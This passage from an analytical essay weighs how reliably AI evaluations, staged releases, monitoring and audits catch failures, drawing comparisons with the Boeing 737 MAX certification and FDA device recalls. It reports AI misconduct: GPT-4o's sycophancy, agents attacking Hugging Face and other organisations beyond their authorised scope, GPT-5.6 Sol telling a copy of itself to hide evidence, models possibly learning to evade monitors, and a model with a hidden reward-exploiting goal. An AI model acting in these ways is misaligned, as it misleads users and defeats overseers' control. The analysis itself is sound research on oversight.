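Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and programming, as well as tests of the model's behaviour. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Those users seemed to like it.

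Experienced staff had also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it either, even though OpenAI's written guidelines discourage it and its researchers had discussed the risk. Managers had to choose between the good test results and these subjective warnings, and they released the update.

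The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring and complaints from users had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin", but he likened the later, fuller account to a good report on a technical outage.

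More users in the A/B test wouldn't have prevented the mistake. The behaviour was common, so even a small group must have encountered it, but OpenAI judged their experience by ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and people who enjoy flattery rate it well. The new reward in training had come from the same kind of rating, so the fault that training had encouraged was likely to pass the test. The experienced staff judged the conversations differently, which made their weak and imprecise warning more valuable than it seemed.

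OpenAI said afterwards that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a release, even when it can't measure them exactly
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates before their release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

### Tests from real use, staged release and monitoring

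Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The results look very different from those of AISI's simulated attacks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
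|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, based on the Hugging Face incident | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's 100 scenarios | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both tests concern attacks outside the authorised scope, but they rank the models in opposite order. The tests don't measure exactly the same thing, because AISI looked for attempts to plant malicious code in other people's projects. Still, the disagreement is a poor sign for convergent validity. Perhaps OpenAI had corrected the behaviour behind the incident without removing a wider tendency. A test based on an incident is good evidence about whether a developer has fixed that problem, but weaker evidence about whether a different problem will occur.

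Testers can also reuse real conversations, keeping the user's genuine questions but removing the old model's last answer and letting the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that the earlier parts of such a conversation still influenced whether models judged it to be real use. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the identity of the original model explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation in judgments. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested where possible.

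Staged release reveals a fault early only if the measurements taken at each stage can detect it. The GPT-4o update passed its first stage with good ratings and failed within three days of its full release. The extra stage for volunteers might work better, because they can describe problems that a rating doesn't capture.

Monitoring can also reveal behaviour that testers didn't anticipate. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol with revealing several incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such obvious misconduct. But it warned that a cleaner record for a future model could be more worrying, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

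These cases show that each remedy can catch failures, but not what share it catches, because nobody has counted the failures it missed. Developers could estimate this share for monitoring by planting simulated violations in usage records and counting how many the monitor finds. If it found 80 of 100, they would know it misses about a fifth of violations like the planted ones. It might miss a much larger share of violations that a model tries to hide.

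### Comparing tests with use

A randomised experiment could measure directly how well behaviour in tests carries over to use. A developer would take real tasks from consenting customers and randomly send half to the ordinary product and half to a test set-up. The same reviewers would judge all the results without knowing which came from the test. Because the tasks were assigned at random, any difference beyond chance would come from the set-up rather than the tasks.

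Suppose a model falsely claims to have finished its work in about 5 percent of cases. With 2,000 tasks from tests and 2,000 from use, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates would be about 1.4 percentage points. If the rates were 5 percent in tests and 9 percent in use, the test would clearly be too optimistic. If they were nearly equal for many behaviours and several generations of models, people would have good reason to rely on such tests.

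Researchers could also check whether this gap is larger in models that are better at recognising tests. If it is, that would support the worry about evaluation awareness, though a gap that stayed small even in the models that recognise tests best would weaken it. To measure the effect of underspecification, developers could repeat the experiment with several copies of a smaller model that differ only in their random seeds.

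The experiment suits faults such as flattery, invented facts and false claims of success, which are common and do limited damage in a single case. Letting a model attack a real company to compare the rate with a simulation would be unethical. For dangerous behaviour, researchers would have to assume that the gap between tests and use resembles the one they measured for milder faults. That assumption would be false if a model hid serious misconduct more carefully than flattery.

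## Do institutions catch the failures they exist to catch?

Some dangerous behaviour will get past any set of tests, so somebody has to decide whether the evidence for a system is good enough, and act if it turns out not to be. Regulators, auditors and internal review boards exist to do this. They can be judged much like a pedestrian detector, by counting what they catch and what they miss. But the count understates what they catch, because faults that reviewers stop before release rarely make the news.

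Civil aviation has one of the best safety records of any regulated industry. For the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from American agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities investigated the industry's worst recent failure. The report gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. American airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years.

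### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The aircraft's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle at which it met the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the first flight, until the pilots lost control.

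Boeing had a written requirement that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that MCAS violated this specification. The reviewers failed to notice the violation.

Many of those reviewers worked for Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets manufacturers' employees check compliance on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87 percent of the certification work, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA office in charge had 47 staff, while Boeing's delegated organisation had 1,500.

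The committee's investigators worked out what Boeing's delegates knew and what they passed on:

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic" | Four delegates knew of this, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training | A delegate agreed to the plan, and investigators found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
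| 2016 | A delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The delegate didn't tell the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Hours later, officials who didn't know of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report in harsh language, but the other inquiries agree with its main points. Not every failure to disclose listed in the table broke a rule. For example, Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, even though federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.

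The FAA's test pilots learned of the redesign in the summer of 2016. Boeing had mentioned MCAS at meetings in 2012 and 2013, though Insurance Journal (2020) notes that the company concentrated on the larger engines and other changes. But Boeing didn't submit certification documents on the modifications, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), and the FAA's offices communicated poorly with one another. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing didn't list MCAS among them, so the FAA's reviewers didn't concentrate on it.

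The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. An auditor who checked only for compliance would therefore have passed the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that compliance wasn't enough because, as systems become more complex, their parts interact in ways that rule-writers didn't foresee.

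Its members thought delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. Most aviation authorities delegate, because manufacturers employ much of the expertise. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently.

### Grounding and return

After the first crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. Its engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the aircraft entered service. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. According to Gates, managers were still reviewing that conclusion when the second aircraft crashed. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

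The aircraft then stayed grounded for 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists what happened during that time. Investigators identified seven safety issues. Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight computers at once, and the FAA audited how Boeing had developed it. Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped assess pilot training. A board of experts who had played no part in the original certification reviewed every proposed change. The FAA also decided to inspect each newly built aircraft itself. According to HSToday, it kept the authority to decide whether the design changes complied with the rules, instead of delegating this to Boeing.

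The second examination was far better than the first, which suggests that the FAA had the powers it needed but not the information or the staff. Withdrawing the aircraft from service also worked, but only after a second crash. When a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. Reform of the approval process has been slower. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and two were still open in June 2026. MCAS escaped attention as new technology in an old design, and one of the two open recommendations concerns how to assess such cases.

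### Recalls of medical devices that use AI

One accident investigation shows in detail how reviewers failed, but not how often they do. Medical device recalls provide more cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled devices through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer usually doesn't need to test the device prospectively on patients.

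Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, both examined whether devices without clinical testing are more likely to be recalled:

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
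| Devices | 950, matched to recalls in November 2024 | 903, authorised by the end of August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%), in 182 recalls | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Link to clinical testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study and 2.6% with one, but little difference after adjustment |

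The early recalls are the clearest warning about the approval process. Lee and colleagues calculate that the share of recalls that came within the first year was about double that for all 510(k) devices. They attribute 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical study might have found.

The evidence that clinical testing prevents recalls is weaker than it looks from the raw percentages. After adjusting for other differences between devices, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study (uncertainty interval 1.6 to 16.8 percent) and a 3.7 percent chance if it had one (1.2 to 12.7 percent). The two intervals overlap almost completely. Recall rates differed much more by product type. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1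 percent of software-only devices. Some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with a learned model. The two samples also come from the same FDA list and overlap heavily, so they are not independent evidence.

Lee and colleagues found an even stronger link between recalls and ownership. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. A simpler explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault, and the analysis didn't adjust for sales.

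A recall means that monitoring found a fault that approval missed, so a low recall rate could mean either that the devices are good or that nobody is watching them closely. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that the manufacturer hadn't labelled as recalls, and an update is the easiest way to repair a learned model quietly. Of the 182 recalls they did count, more than half were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

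### The AI industry's record in 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have a much shorter record, and some of the worst incidents in it happened during testing. In 2026, models in cybersecurity evaluations acted against real organisations because the evaluations were misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations in this way, in evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. One outside firm had run some of the misconfigured evaluations for several developers.

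An evaluator can evidently create danger as well as check for it, so somebody else should inspect the safeguards around its tests. Developers who share an evaluator also share its mistakes. If three developers hire the same firm and it makes the same configuration error each time, their three reports amount to one opinion about whether the set-up is safe. However, a firm that works for several developers is well placed to notice a pattern that each of them would dismiss as bad luck.

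Aviation regulators can revoke a bad contractor's certificate. The FAA did this to the Florida company that had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the first 737 MAX that crashed, after an investigation found that the company hadn't kept proper records or shown that its staff and equipment were adequate. AI evaluators generally don't need a certificate, so regulators can't use this remedy against them.

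The break-in at Hugging Face shows how slowly a developer can learn what its own models have done. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The follow-up was more like an aviation inquiry, because two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident and published their own reports in August.

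OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that institutions do catch such failures. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but shelved it after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's managers had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite warnings from experienced staff, but this time they gave up a product launch because of a test result.

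This is still only one case, and the company made its decision after a summer of incidents, while federal investigators were examining the industry. Nobody can say whether the same test result would have stopped a release without the incidents and the investigation. Outsiders also can't tell how many models with similar faults passed earlier internal tests. And a developer can still use a model internally after withholding it from customers, and the model could do harm there if it exceeds its authorised scope.

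### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Neither Boeing's delegates nor the FAA's own staff had both the access and the independence that the job required. The delegates had excellent access to the aircraft, the engineers and the test results, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of those who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing didn't pay the FAA's staff, but they relied on it for information.

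An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent other teams to repeat the measurements. These teams found that 59 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the auditors had reported 7 percent.

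The researchers then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other teams recheck some of the readings. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate work. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories polluted less.

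The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Rechecking was possible only because a chimney emits a definite quantity that a second team can measure. An auditor's judgment that an AI model is "acceptably safe" is much harder to recheck, which makes it easier for a company to find an auditor with a convenient opinion.

AI developers could adopt the same arrangement by paying a levy into a common fund and letting a public body choose an auditor for each model. Auditors would no longer face the threat of losing the next contract, but they would still depend on developers for access. METR still needs developers to provide their models, even though it has said it doesn't accept payment from them for its evaluations. A developer can also stop outside testing for good reasons. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity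 evaluations while it improved its safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, but Boeing's delegates were embedded too. People who work inside a company may come to share its assumptions or fear for their jobs. Embedded evaluators would be more useful if somebody else paid them, if the company couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome finding, and if they could report directly to a regulator. A legal right to documents, models and staff would matter just as much, provided the auditors knew what to ask for. The FAA could have demanded more information about MCAS, but its staff didn't know they needed it.

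### Whether layers of checking fail together

Boeing's engineers assessed the 737 MAX, the company's delegates reviewed their work, FAA specialists reviewed what the delegates sent them, and pilots were the last defence. These layers gave less protection against a fatal oversight than they should have, because they all relied on information from Boeing, and the engineers, delegates and specialists accepted similar assumptions about how quickly pilots would react.

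A simple calculation shows how much such shared weaknesses cost. Suppose a product has 1,000 faults and each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of them. If A and B are the events that the first and second reviewer miss a fault, the probability that both miss it is

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A)

Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of them. If the reviewers fail independently, the second misses 10 of the 100 faults that the first missed, so 1 percent of all the faults remain. But some faults are hard for everybody. If the second reviewer misses 60 of those 100 faults, 6 percent remain. Her overall accuracy is the same in both cases, because she still misses 100 faults in total, but more of them are faults that the first reviewer also missed.

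A less accurate second reviewer may therefore be the better choice. If the first reviewer misses 10 percent of faults and the second independently misses 30 percent, together they would miss 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent. That is half as many as would remain with the more accurate second reviewer, who shares the first's blind spots.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simulated missile-defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

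The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. Several programmers had mishandled the same awkward cases in geometry, although they had never discussed the problem.

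Duplication still helped, because on most of the inputs that caused any failure, only one program was wrong. The experiment used students and a single small problem, so engineers can't assume the factor of ten applies elsewhere. But the experiment does show that keeping people apart doesn't make their mistakes independent when they find the same cases difficult.

The same question arises when one language model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly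 correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues' 60 percent is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This is a different measure from the 60 percent in the example of the two reviewers. An auditor needs to know how often the second model errs when the first does. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both answer correctly will seem to share a mistake if the key is wrong.

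*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, which is a more direct problem for auditing. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this trend continues, developers who replace human reviewers with increasingly capable models could add layers of review and still end up with less protection. An organisation of agents built on one model family, such as the one Waites described, is especially exposed to this risk.

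Reviewers are less likely to miss the same problems if they use different evidence, not just different staff. A radar-based guard, for example, can work in the dark when a camera can't. Similarly, one auditor could examine a model's training data while a second tests its behaviour and a third studies incident reports from customers. Having two teams run the same public benchmark on the same model helps much less.

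### Data that would show whether AI audits work

Audits could be useless even if auditors followed the rules exactly. This problem predates AI auditing. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that safety standards specify which measures engineers should apply to software but define no metric for how well those measures work.

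The most direct test is to plant a fault and see whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model whose hidden goal was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This is encouraging evidence that audits can work, and it supports the demand for deeper access. But the study tested only one model, and all the teams knew there was something to find. A fairer trial would include some sound models, so that researchers could also count false alarms.

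Planted faults also reveal how much two auditors' blind spots overlap, which their ordinary reports can't. When two auditors work separately, statisticians can estimate the total number of faults from the number that both found. If the first finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimate is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

In the example with 1,000 faults, each reviewer finds 900. If they miss 60 of the same faults, they have 860 in common and find 940 between them. The formula gives 900 × 900 / 860, or about 942, so the reviewers would conclude that they had overlooked about two faults when they had overlooked 60. The formula assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently, so when each finds a fixed number, the more faults they both miss, the lower its estimate of how many they overlooked. Researchers who plant the faults know the true total and don't need this assumption.

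Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so researchers would also have to compare audits with what happens after release. They would need a public register of audits to do this. Each entry would state, before the release, what the auditor examined, who paid, what access the developer refused and which failures the auditor considered likely. It would also record whether the developer changed, delayed or shelved the model as a result. Otherwise the register would include auditing's failures but omit successes such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Incident reports would need to include how much people had used each model, because ten incidents in a million uses is a thousand times the rate of ten in a billion.

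Comparing audited models with unaudited ones would be misleading. Developers are likely to seek the most thorough audits for their most capable models, which may also cause the most serious incidents, so audits could appear to make models more dangerous. A public body could avoid this by randomly assigning auditors or the depth of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Even then, getting an answer would take years. Suppose 30 models enter such a trial in a year, and thorough audits cut the share with a serious incident from 20 to 10 percent. With 15 models in each group, researchers would expect about three models to have incidents in one group and one or two in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. To detect the effect reliably, they would need about 200 models in each group, which would take more than 13 years at that pace. Planted faults could provide useful evidence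 much sooner, because researchers can create as many test cases as their resources allow.
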